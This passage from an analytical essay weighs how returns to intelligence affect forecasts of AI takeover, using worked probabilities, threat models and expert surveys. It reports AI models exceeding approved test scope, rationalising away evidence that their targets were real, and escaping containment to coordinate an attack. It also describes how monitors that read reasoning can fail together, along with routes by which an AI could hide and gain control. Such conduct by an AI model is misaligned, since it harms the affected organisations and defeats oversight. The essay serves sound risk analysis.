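The pace of AI research in 2027 should help show how high the returns on cognitive reinvestment are. If METR's twofold speed-up becomes fourfold and then eightfold, those returns are high, at least for a while. If it stays near two because experiments need more computing power than companies can buy, the dates in the latest *AI 2027* update will pass without much happening. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it automates the research that improves it. They accept that their framework will have failed if, within a decade, AI that can match top humans at nearly everything is built and in use.

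As Tadepalli's objection implies, speeding up AI research isn't enough to transform the world. The next evidence to watch is whether models that improve quickly at AI research also improve at work that is hard to verify, such as Epoch's tasks or open-ended research papers. If models keep proving theorems but reviewers keep rejecting their papers, AI will probably become capable of doing most of the economy's work later than its progress in mathematics suggests.

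One could measure the lag by recording, for each kind of work, when AI first did it as well as a competent professional and when AI was doing half of it. If AI speeds up its own adoption, the lag should be shorter for abilities that arrive later. A lag of eight years for one task, then four for the next and two for the one after would be hard to reconcile with the view that organisations always need decades to adapt. But AI speeding up its own adoption might not explain the whole decline, because a firm that already has an AI contract can start using a new ability without signing another.

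Profits would provide a further test. If AI gives bold adopters a large advantage, their profits should rise well above those of cautious firms in the same industry within a few years. If they don't, the boldest adopters can't be setting the pace of adoption for other firms. The comparison would have to account for well-run firms being more likely to adopt AI. It would also work poorly in industries where all firms adopt at once and pass the savings on to their customers.

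## How the belief moves estimates of AI takeover

A firm can earn a great deal from AI without losing control of it. A forecast of takeover therefore has to consider what AI systems will try to do as well as what they could do. One way is to split the probability into two parts:

P(takeover) = P(AI systems seek power against human wishes) × P(they succeed if they seek it).

If AI systems have a 30 percent chance of seeking power and would then have a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the probability of takeover is 3 percent. A belief in high returns to intelligence mostly raises the estimated chance of success.

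If returns to intelligence are high, an AI needs less capability to take control. An AI that could do so would arrive sooner after the first models that behave worryingly, so people would get less warning and fewer chances to correct mistakes. Countermeasures would also be weaker, because guards and monitoring programs stop the plans that somebody prepared for, and a much better planner would find others.

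### A worked example

Two hypothetical forecasters agree that AI systems have a 30 percent chance of seeking power against human wishes. They also agree that developers could first notice the problem in a version too weak to do much harm, and that AI capability then doubles every six months. Both give the developers a 30 percent chance of finding the problem and fixing it for good in each six-month period.

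The forecaster who expects high returns thinks an AI four times as capable as the early version could take control. That AI would arrive after a year, so the developers get two chances to fix it, and the probability that they fail both times is 0.7², or 49 percent. The forecaster who expects low returns thinks the AI would have to be 64 times as capable, which takes three years. The developers get six chances in that time, and the probability that they fail every time is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. An unfixed AI must still get past human countermeasures, and the forecasters disagree about that step too.

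| | High returns | Low returns |
|---|---|---|
| AI seeks power | 30% | 30% |
| Developers fail to fix it in time | 49% | 12% |
| It then defeats human countermeasures | 60% | 20% |
| Takeover | 8.8% | 0.7% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 12. The extra chances to fix the problem account for a factor of four, and the stronger countermeasures for a factor of three.

Six chances to catch a problem help much less if they all share the same blind spot. In the extreme case, a problem that escapes the first check escapes every later one, so both forecasters should put the chance of failure at 70 percent. Their estimates of takeover then become 12.6 and 4.2 percent, only a threefold difference. More time therefore helps mainly if developers use it to check for problems in new ways.

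Disagreement about the AI's goals can outweigh disagreement about returns to intelligence. Suppose the forecaster who expects high returns thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of seeking power, and the one who expects low returns thinks it has a 90 percent chance. With the other numbers as in the table, the forecaster who expects low returns gives the higher estimate of takeover, 2.1 percent compared with 1.5 percent.

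### Whether AI systems would seek power

High returns to intelligence would make an AI better at gaining power, but wouldn't give it a reason to try. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person and has never sought anything outside the game. Whether a more general AI would seek power depends mostly on the goals it acquires in training and how it pursues them.

The usual argument that an AI would seek power is that money, computers and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. An AI that chooses actions for their consequences would therefore tend to pursue them, whether it wanted to cure cancer or prove theorems. But this argument applies best to an AI that pursues a goal over a long time with few limits on its methods. An AI that cares about staying within its instructions could see that more computers would help and still not take them. Nobody knows how reliably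 training produces one kind of AI rather than the other.

Returns to intelligence partly affect whether an AI attempts a takeover. Suppose an AI values full control at 100, continuing to work for people at 20, and getting caught at zero. It gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If returns are high enough to lift its chance above that, it makes the attempt. Otherwise it keeps working, and its owners may never learn that it would have preferred full control.

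High returns could also make AI systems less likely to seek power, since an AI that is very good at research could help people learn how to give AI safer goals. But companies that expect to gain enormously from being first have more reason to rush their tests, which could make power-seeking more likely. Because these effects oppose each other, someone who learns only that returns are high has little reason to change their estimate of whether AI will seek power.

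### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination, depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days, a project a few months ahead can complete it before its rivals begin, but if it takes decades, the rivals have time to copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or steal its software.

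The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage a six-month lead therefore gives. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival. If capability doubles every week, the leader is 2^26, or about 67 million, times as capable. A 1.4-fold lead would be decisive only if relative returns to intelligence were extremely high.

The leader must also turn its capability into control. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, summarises Bostrom's account of how an AI could do this. Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers" in AI research, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and developing weapons. The AI doesn't have to start with all of them, because one that excels at AI research could give itself the rest.

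This account assumes high returns at each stage. Returns on cognitive reinvestment have to be high enough for the AI's lead to grow before rivals catch up. The AI then has to be able to use its intelligence to develop new technology quickly and defeat people trying to stop it. If weapons still take years to build, an AI a million times better than its rivals at programming could still lack a decisive advantage until the weapons are ready, unless it can win by programming alone.

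The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom argues that governments hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI. Their leaders fear losing what they have, disagree with one another and have moral scruples. He may be right, but the early American arsenal was also small, so we can't tell whether the United States chose not to use a decisive advantage or never had one.

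### Genius and speed in war

Political scientists who study war tend to doubt that a lead in intelligence would be decisive. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) expects that if one country had an AI that made better and faster military decisions than any person, that country would gain real advantages, but smaller ones than people imagine.

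One reason is that armies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose a defender has enough troops to hold only one of two mountain passes and tosses a coin to choose. An attacker who has to commit in advance picks the undefended pass half the time, however intelligent the attacker is. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would often lose. His main historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If their generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AI might have identified this plan as the best gamble available, but it could still have failed.

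However, a coin toss only stops the attacker from predicting the defender's choice. An attacker who can watch the roads or read the defender's messages doesn't have to guess, and a better planner may find a third route through the mountains. An AI that nobody suspects can also wait for better odds, which generals in the middle of a war often can't. But if it has to gamble, it may get only one attempt, because people who discover a failed takeover will try to shut it down.

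Speed has limits too. Weisiger observes that both sides in Ukraine have countered each other's drones with jamming and even simple nets. Modern firepower destroys weapon systems near the front so quickly that an army run by AI would constantly need new equipment, and its success would depend on how fast factories could supply it. This objection is strong for the first years after such an AI appears, but it would be much weaker against Binder's fully automated economy, which could soon outproduce any ordinary rival.

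Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle because they are easier to hide than to find, and even one that reached its target could do intolerable damage. Weisiger can therefore hardly imagine a rational government trying to destroy a rival's whole arsenal. But he is writing about one country attacking another. A rogue AI running in data centres across many countries has no capital city to threaten, and a government that bombed those data centres would damage its own economy or its allies'. The AI would still have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, because it would need power stations and chip factories to survive.

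Victory on the battlefield may not bring political control either. The United States had overwhelming military force in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and he expects people who suspect AI propaganda to resist more fiercely. An AI might tolerate losses that American voters would not. But until robots could run the economy, the AI would need many millions of people to keep working, and a hostile population can strike or sabotage machinery.

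He thinks an AI would be most likely to clearly outperform people at cyberattacks. But he notes that armies and utilities keep some critical systems off outside networks, and that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in the Ukraine war. Together, his objections make conquest by force look hard. They apply less to an AI that gains access secretly or that people put in charge because it is useful.

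### Extinction and takeover

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Sociable, the study examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, and found it unlikely that AI could currently do so on its own. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the lead author, Michael Vermeer, and his colleagues considered extinction possible but extremely difficult to cause, and thought pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

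People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. Killing 99.99 percent of the world's eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive. Vermeer and his colleagues thought an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: to have extinction as its goal, to control the physical systems that create the threat, to get people to help it or keep them from noticing, and to keep running after society collapsed.

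These requirements are much stricter than those for takeover. An AI can control a world full of living people, and it has good reason to keep them alive while it depends on them to run power stations. The 800,000 survivors in the example would also be unable to govern anything. Once an AI had firm control, it would have no time pressure, which would make even extinction easier to bring about. RAND's result is therefore a good reason to lower an estimate of sudden extinction but only a weak reason to lower an estimate of takeover.

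Two of the requirements do apply to takeover. The AI has to control important physical systems, and it has to get human help or avoid human attention for long enough. High returns to intelligence make both easier. Someone who thinks that a clever newcomer rarely wins much trust, or that secrets rarely last, should find the study more reassuring than someone who expects a superintelligence to win trust and keep secrets.

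### Defenders with AI of their own

An AI seeking power would probably not be the only capable one. Governments and companies would have others, which could search for intruders, repair software and warn people about suspicious plans. If those AIs stayed loyal, high relative returns would help the defenders whenever they had the better AI. A belief in high returns therefore raises estimates of takeover risk most among people who expect the most capable AI to be disloyal.

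Attackers have some advantage even against a loyal and equally capable AI, because they can choose where to strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 critical systems, each with a 99.9 percent chance of withstanding attack. The chance that all of them hold is 37 percent. If the defenders' AI repairs enough flaws to raise each system's chance to 99.99 percent, the chance that all hold rises to 90 percent. But an attacker who breaks into one of these systems is still far from controlling the country.

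Karnofsky replies that a balance of power protects people only if the AIs don't join forces. If AI systems share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate, their total strength relative to humans' matters most, and it hardly matters how many companies and governments own them. Models trained by similar methods on similar data could plausibly develop similar faults. But two AIs that both want power for themselves have conflicting goals, just as two dictators do, and each could gain by betraying the other to its owners.

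He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people can quickly go from obeying to fighting once they see that others will fight too. An AI might similarly behave well for years because it judges that acting alone would fail. If so, good behaviour by weak AI systems is poor evidence about what strong ones would do, whatever the returns to intelligence are.

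### Great numbers of human-level AIs

Karnofsky also thinks AI could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people, if enough AIs worked together. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then find ways to run more copies on each computer, and earn money to rent more computers.

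The number of copies comes from dividing the operations used in training by the operations needed to run one copy. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and a copy uses 10^14 operations a second. Over a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, a copy needs about 3.15 × 10^21 operations, so the computing power used for training would be enough to run roughly 320 million copies for a year. If better methods cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 10,000 but didn't change the number needed to run a copy, the result would be only 32,000 copies. A large company could still run far more, because it would own many more computers than it used for that training, but the argument needs an estimate of the world's computing power, not just of the computing power used in one training run.

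Karnofsky expects the AIs to find places where people can't switch off their servers, for example by recruiting people to rent property for them, or by seeming to work for a company while using its servers for their own purposes. He also expects businesses to do much of the work of spreading AI through the economy, including to robots and weapons, because it is profitable. The AIs would then start with many of the resources that a small group of conquerors would have to seize.

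His argument doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but bottlenecks still apply. A hundred million skilled workers who can act only through the Internet can't mine copper or guard a building unless people or robots do it for them. So someone who expects low returns because humans are already close to the best possible performance should still worry about the number of AIs. Someone who expects low returns because physical inputs and permission are scarce can worry less, though an attacker needs much less output than an economy does.

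Large numbers also help only if the AIs cooperate. In 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped containment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's investigation, the escaped models coordinated as a "collective". MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes independent investigators' estimates that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents also came into conflict. The incident shows that hundreds of AIs can cooperate on a harmful project. It is weak evidence about hundreds of millions, which would have far more to coordinate and would be much harder to hide.

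### Gradual loss of human influence

People might lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less need to give people what they want.

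Suppose a government collects 70 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would cost it most of its revenue, so it has to listen to workers. If machines later do nine tenths of that work and the government taxes their owners instead, the same strike would cost it 7 percent of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

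The changes could reinforce one another. Firms that rely on AI would have the money to lobby for laws that favour it, and governments could use AI to replace many of the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. People might see what was happening but be unable to stop it, because any firm or country that kept people in their jobs would fall behind its competitors.

One objection is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners, for example, vote, own shares and receive an income. But pensioners belong to families and countries whose younger members still work. We have little experience of a society that needs hardly anyone's cooperation, and laws protect property only if institutions reliably enforce them.

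For this route, AI must be cheap and good enough to replace people, but it need not be much cleverer than they are. Even if the best possible accountant were no better than today's best, firms would still switch to an AI that did the same work for a tenth of the price. Low returns to intelligence don't protect anyone's influence if they come from slow experiments or scarce copper. Bottlenecks offer more protection if they consist of work that only people can do, because institutions would still need those people.

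Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI to seek power, so the multiplication at the start of this section does not include it. Suppose both forecasters in the worked example add a 5 percent chance of losing control in this way. Their totals are then about 13.8 and 5.7 percent. The estimate of the forecaster who expects low returns is now eight times what it was, and the higher estimate is less than 2.5 times the lower one, down from 12 times.

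### Models that entered outside systems

In 2026, incidents involving AI models provided some evidence about both parts of the probability. Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had approved and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

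Anthropic found no sign, in the four incidents it disclosed itself, that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other AIs or tried to hide what they had done. It did find that they were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from earlier points, it usually continued. So the models did harmful things without seeking power, which supports the worry that an AI will cross boundaries to finish a task but offers little support for the view that current models want control.

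The incidents also show that access to a system falls far short of lasting power. A model that gets into a company's database has obtained information. To gain lasting power, it would have to keep its access after the company noticed and turn what it had found into money, computers or allies. The tests gave the models no reason to try this, so we don't know how well they would have done. The incidents do show that capable models can get past some real defences, one of the steps that sceptics might have expected to be hard.

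People had mixed success in noticing and correcting such behaviour. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models behaved harmfully about 30 percent of the time. The improvement suggests that developers can reduce a problem once they know about it, although models may behave differently outside a simulation.

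The worked example assumes that each check is independent, but monitors that all rely on a model's reasoning could fail together. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated as true the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. If several monitors share the same weakness, adding more of that kind would give little extra protection.

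### METR's judgement of the risk

In August 2026 Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought that Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

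Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. If the judgement is right, the models of July 2026 were safe mostly because they would have failed at a takeover, rather than because anyone could be sure they wouldn't attempt one.

How long that protection lasts depends on returns to intelligence. If returns are high, it might end once models become only a few times more capable. If returns are low, they might have to improve enormously, or might never become capable enough without robots and human allies. The two forecasters in the worked example could both accept METR's judgement, yet one would expect about a year of safety and the other three.

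Faster AI research would shorten both periods. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI doubled the pace at which capability grows, the period would shrink to six months for the forecaster who expects high returns and to a year and a half for the other. The developers would also have half as many chances to find the problem, unless AI also doubled the pace of their safety research.

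## Whether the belief explains why short timelines and high risk go together

If people who expect transformative AI soon also fear takeover more, the short timeline itself may be the reason, because faster AI research gives developers less time to find problems. This can raise an estimate of takeover risk without changing anyone's view of returns to intelligence. Alternatively, a belief in large returns may produce both the short timeline and the worry. The belief would then be a common cause of the two estimates, and neither would need to affect the other.

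### One belief and two estimates

Suppose that large returns would imply an 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2035 and a 40 percent chance of takeover this century, while small returns would imply 30 percent and 5 percent. A forecaster who isn't sure which is true averages the two cases, weighting each by how likely it seems. One who is 90 percent sure of large returns gives transformative AI by 2035 a probability of

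0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%,

and gives takeover a probability of

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%.

| Confidence that returns are large | Transformative AI by 2035 | Takeover this century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 75% | 36.5% |

Each extra 10 points of confidence adds 5 points to the first estimate and 3.5 to the second. A survey of such people would find a strong link between short timelines and high risk, though none of them inferred one from the other.

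Short timelines and high estimates of risk don't go together among people who agree about returns. Suppose everyone in a group is 90 percent sure that returns are large. One member expects a shortage of computer chips and lowers the probability of a short timeline from 75 percent to 60. Another distrusts the way companies train AI and raises the probability of takeover from 36.5 percent to 50. Someone who worries about chips has no particular reason to trust the training, so within this group we can't infer a person's estimate of takeover from their timeline. A survey could test this by asking about returns as well as dates and takeover, then checking whether short timelines still go with high estimates of takeover among people who give the same answer about returns.

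Imprecise survey answers would make the belief seem to explain less than it does. Suppose the belief has a correlation of 0.6 with each forecast and nothing else connects the forecasts. Their correlation with each other is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. A perfect survey question would lower this to zero when we compare people who give the same answer. But people may struggle to express their view of returns in a survey. If their answers have a correlation of only 0.7 with what they really think, the same comparison lowers the correlation between the forecasts only to about 0.22. A careless analyst would mistake the 0.22 for a direct effect of timelines on risk.

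### How a short timeline could raise risk directly

Suppose everyone agrees about returns to intelligence, and safety researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI. If that AI arrives in 2035, nine years from now, there is a 63 percent chance that they won't have found one. If it arrives in 2055, the chance is 23 percent. If an AI that nobody can reliably control has a 50 percent chance of taking over, the risk of takeover is 32 percent for arrival in 2035 and 11 percent for arrival in 2055. The difference would be smaller if researchers learned mostly from nearly finished systems, because extra years spent studying weak ones would then help less.

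Deadlines in survey questions also connect the two forecasts. Someone who expects AI capable of takeover in 2150 has to give a probability near zero for takeover by 2100, even if they are certain that takeover would soon follow the AI's arrival. Asking about the first 50 years after its arrival would remove this effect.

The two explanations predict different things:

| Evidence | If belief about returns explains the link | If short timelines raise risk directly |
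|---|---|---|
| People who agree about returns | Dates and risk are unrelated | Earlier dates go with higher risk |
| People who agree about dates | Belief in larger returns goes with higher risk | Belief about returns makes no difference |
| News that affects only the date, such as cheaper chips | Risk estimates stay the same | Risk estimates rise |

If both explanations are partly right, the link should shrink among people who agree about returns but not disappear.

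### Sceptics and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied why people disagree about AI risk. It ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, 169 forecasters took part, about half of them experts and half superforecasters. The AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent (a figure repeated in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*), while the median superforecaster put it at 0.4 percent. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so differences in their short-term forecasts don't explain the gap.

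For a follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting, and could summarise each other's arguments well, but barely converged. The main measure was existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

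| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century but disagreed greatly about what it would do to the world. Disagreement about returns to intelligence would produce this pattern, and the sceptics' reasons sound like reasons for low returns. They expected many important tasks to go on needing people and thought robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent. Some members of the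 concerned group thought an AI could act through people and computers without robots. When the researchers asked for the sceptics' best arguments, one participant answered that intelligence "may not be as useful or sufficient" for existential risk without data, energy or robot bodies.

But two people could both give 90 percent in the first row of the table even if one expects powerful AI in 2035 and the other in 2090. The third row is also hard to interpret. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of AIs that served their interests.

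Other answers fit the common-cause model less well. In the model, very fast growth is evidence of large returns, so it should raise everyone's estimate of the risk. Yet only 10 of the 22 participants said that growth above 15 percent would make them more worried. Eight, including six of the 11 in the concerned group, said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, so it can be evidence of safe AI as well as of large returns.

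The concerned group's estimates also depended heavily on AI's goals. Its median member would have lowered their risk estimate from 25 to 2 percent if researchers found a convincing theoretical solution to misalignment. So even if believing in large returns is necessary for the group's level of worry, it is far from sufficient.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

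| Period in which AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

A survey that stopped at 2100 would have made the concerned and sceptical groups look much further apart than they were over the full thousand years. So at least part of the link between short timelines and high risk probably comes from asking about risk by a fixed date. The groups still disagreed about the worst outcomes this century, with the concerned group giving a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 and the sceptics giving 0.02 percent.

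A few participants also reasoned directly from timelines to risk. The researchers asked participants what they would think if evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. One concerned participant started from a risk of 35 percent and added 10 points "for shorter timelines". Another thought the finding would shorten timelines but also make a good policy response more likely, and didn't know which effect would be larger.

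These results can't establish how strong the common cause is. Choosing people from the extremes exaggerates any link between risk estimates and other beliefs. The groups also differed in many other ways. Staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. That group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Someone who trusts long arguments may accept separate arguments for large returns to intelligence, short timelines and dangerous AI goals, so that trust could itself be a common cause. The blog post *On different worldviews* similarly traces the dispute between the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor to a difference in worldview more than to concrete predictions.

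### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Superforecasters no longer give later dates than experts, at least on this question.

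In the next round, in May and June, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a disaster by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The table shows these estimates beside a forecast from the earlier round of the year by which AI will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours.

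| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks | Median chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 70% |
| Experts | 2030 | 62% |
| Public | 2037 | 35% |

The groups that predict earlier dates also expect more harm. But with only three groups, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, and a disaster of this size is very different from a takeover. Comparing individuals would be much more informative.

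The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid case it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work.

A common cause could produce these answers even if speed had no direct effect on risk. The forecaster in the first example is 50 percent sure of large returns. If transformative AI arrives by 2035, the forecaster's confidence in large returns rises to 0.4/0.55, or 73 percent, and the estimated probability of takeover rises to 30.5 percent. If it does not arrive by then, the estimated probability of takeover falls to 12.8 percent. These two estimates differ by a factor of 2.4, even though the arrival date has no effect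 on takeover in this example.

The forecasters' explanations are better evidence. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. So people do accept the direct effect when asked to think about speed. That effect may explain only part of the fivefold difference, since the rapid scenario also describes much more capable AI.

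### What other surveys asked

The best evidence that people disagree about returns comes from economics. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Two economists who both give rapid AI progress a 50 percent chance disagree about its effects if one thinks it would bring 7 percent annual growth and the other 3 percent. They disagree about pace if both think rapid progress would bring 7 percent growth, but one gives it a 50 percent chance and the other 10 percent.

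Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about AI's effects. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), differences between the scenarios for AI progress accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts. The rest includes each person's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between people. Even with extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, the economists typically expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, up from 2.4 percent in 2025. In the *Roots of Disagreement* study, the concerned group gave a 43 percent chance to growth more than four times as fast.

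The economists' forecasts concern growth, jobs and wealth, so they tell us about absolute returns and nothing about who would win a contest for control. Surveys about risk tend to have the opposite gap:

- In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2047 as their median year for human-level AI. When the survey asked about the automation of labour instead, the median changed by more than 69 years.
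- Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those who knew least about AI safety worried least about catastrophe. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the results, the experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.
- In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists what they rated, including the probability and severity of harm and who was most vulnerable. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results within five years if nobody acted, according to the University of Queensland (2026). Catastrophic could mean over a million deaths, but also financial losses above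 $100 billion.

The 69-year gap is a reason for caution about any measured link between dates and risk. If a change in wording moves the typical answer that far, individual answers must be very noisy, and that noise would hide part of a real link. Field's clusters suggest another possible cause of the link. People who see AI as an agent may expect it both to automate whole jobs soon and to escape control, whatever they think about returns to intelligence.

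None of these surveys asked people directly about returns to intelligence and compared the answers with their timelines and estimates of takeover risk, so the common-cause claim is untested in that form. An earlier round of the panel came close. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the questions in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* to learn whether people expect AI to speed up its own development. Those questions concern returns on cognitive reinvestment, and someone can expect those returns to be large but still doubt that an AI could defeat an army.

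One participant in *Roots of Disagreement* put the question about conflict to a sceptic by asking him to imagine that an alien species appeared on Earth, far more intelligent than us and wanting a different atmosphere. Would the sceptic be terrified, or still think that humans are hard to kill? If he would be terrified, their disagreement must be about whether such an AI is coming, and if not, it is about what intelligence can do. The sceptic wouldn't rule out either scenario, and the conversation ended without an answer.

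A survey could ask thousands of people a similar question, such as how likely an AI of a specified ability would be to succeed if it existed in 2030 and tried to take control. Because the question fixes the AI's ability, date and goals, differences in the answers would mostly reflect beliefs about relative returns. A second question could ask how fast the economy would grow if the same AI were cooperative. Detecting a leftover correlation of 0.2 between predicted AI dates and risk estimates would take about 200 people. The expert panel is big enough, since 264 experts and superforecasters answered both its first and eighth rounds.

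### Large returns without a near date

Yudkowsky argued for very large returns to intelligence in 2008, when few people expected transformative AI soon. His argument with Hanson didn't depend on when an AI would first be able to improve itself. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined large returns with a fairly distant date for human-level AI. It cited a survey whose median date was around 2040 to 2050, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*.

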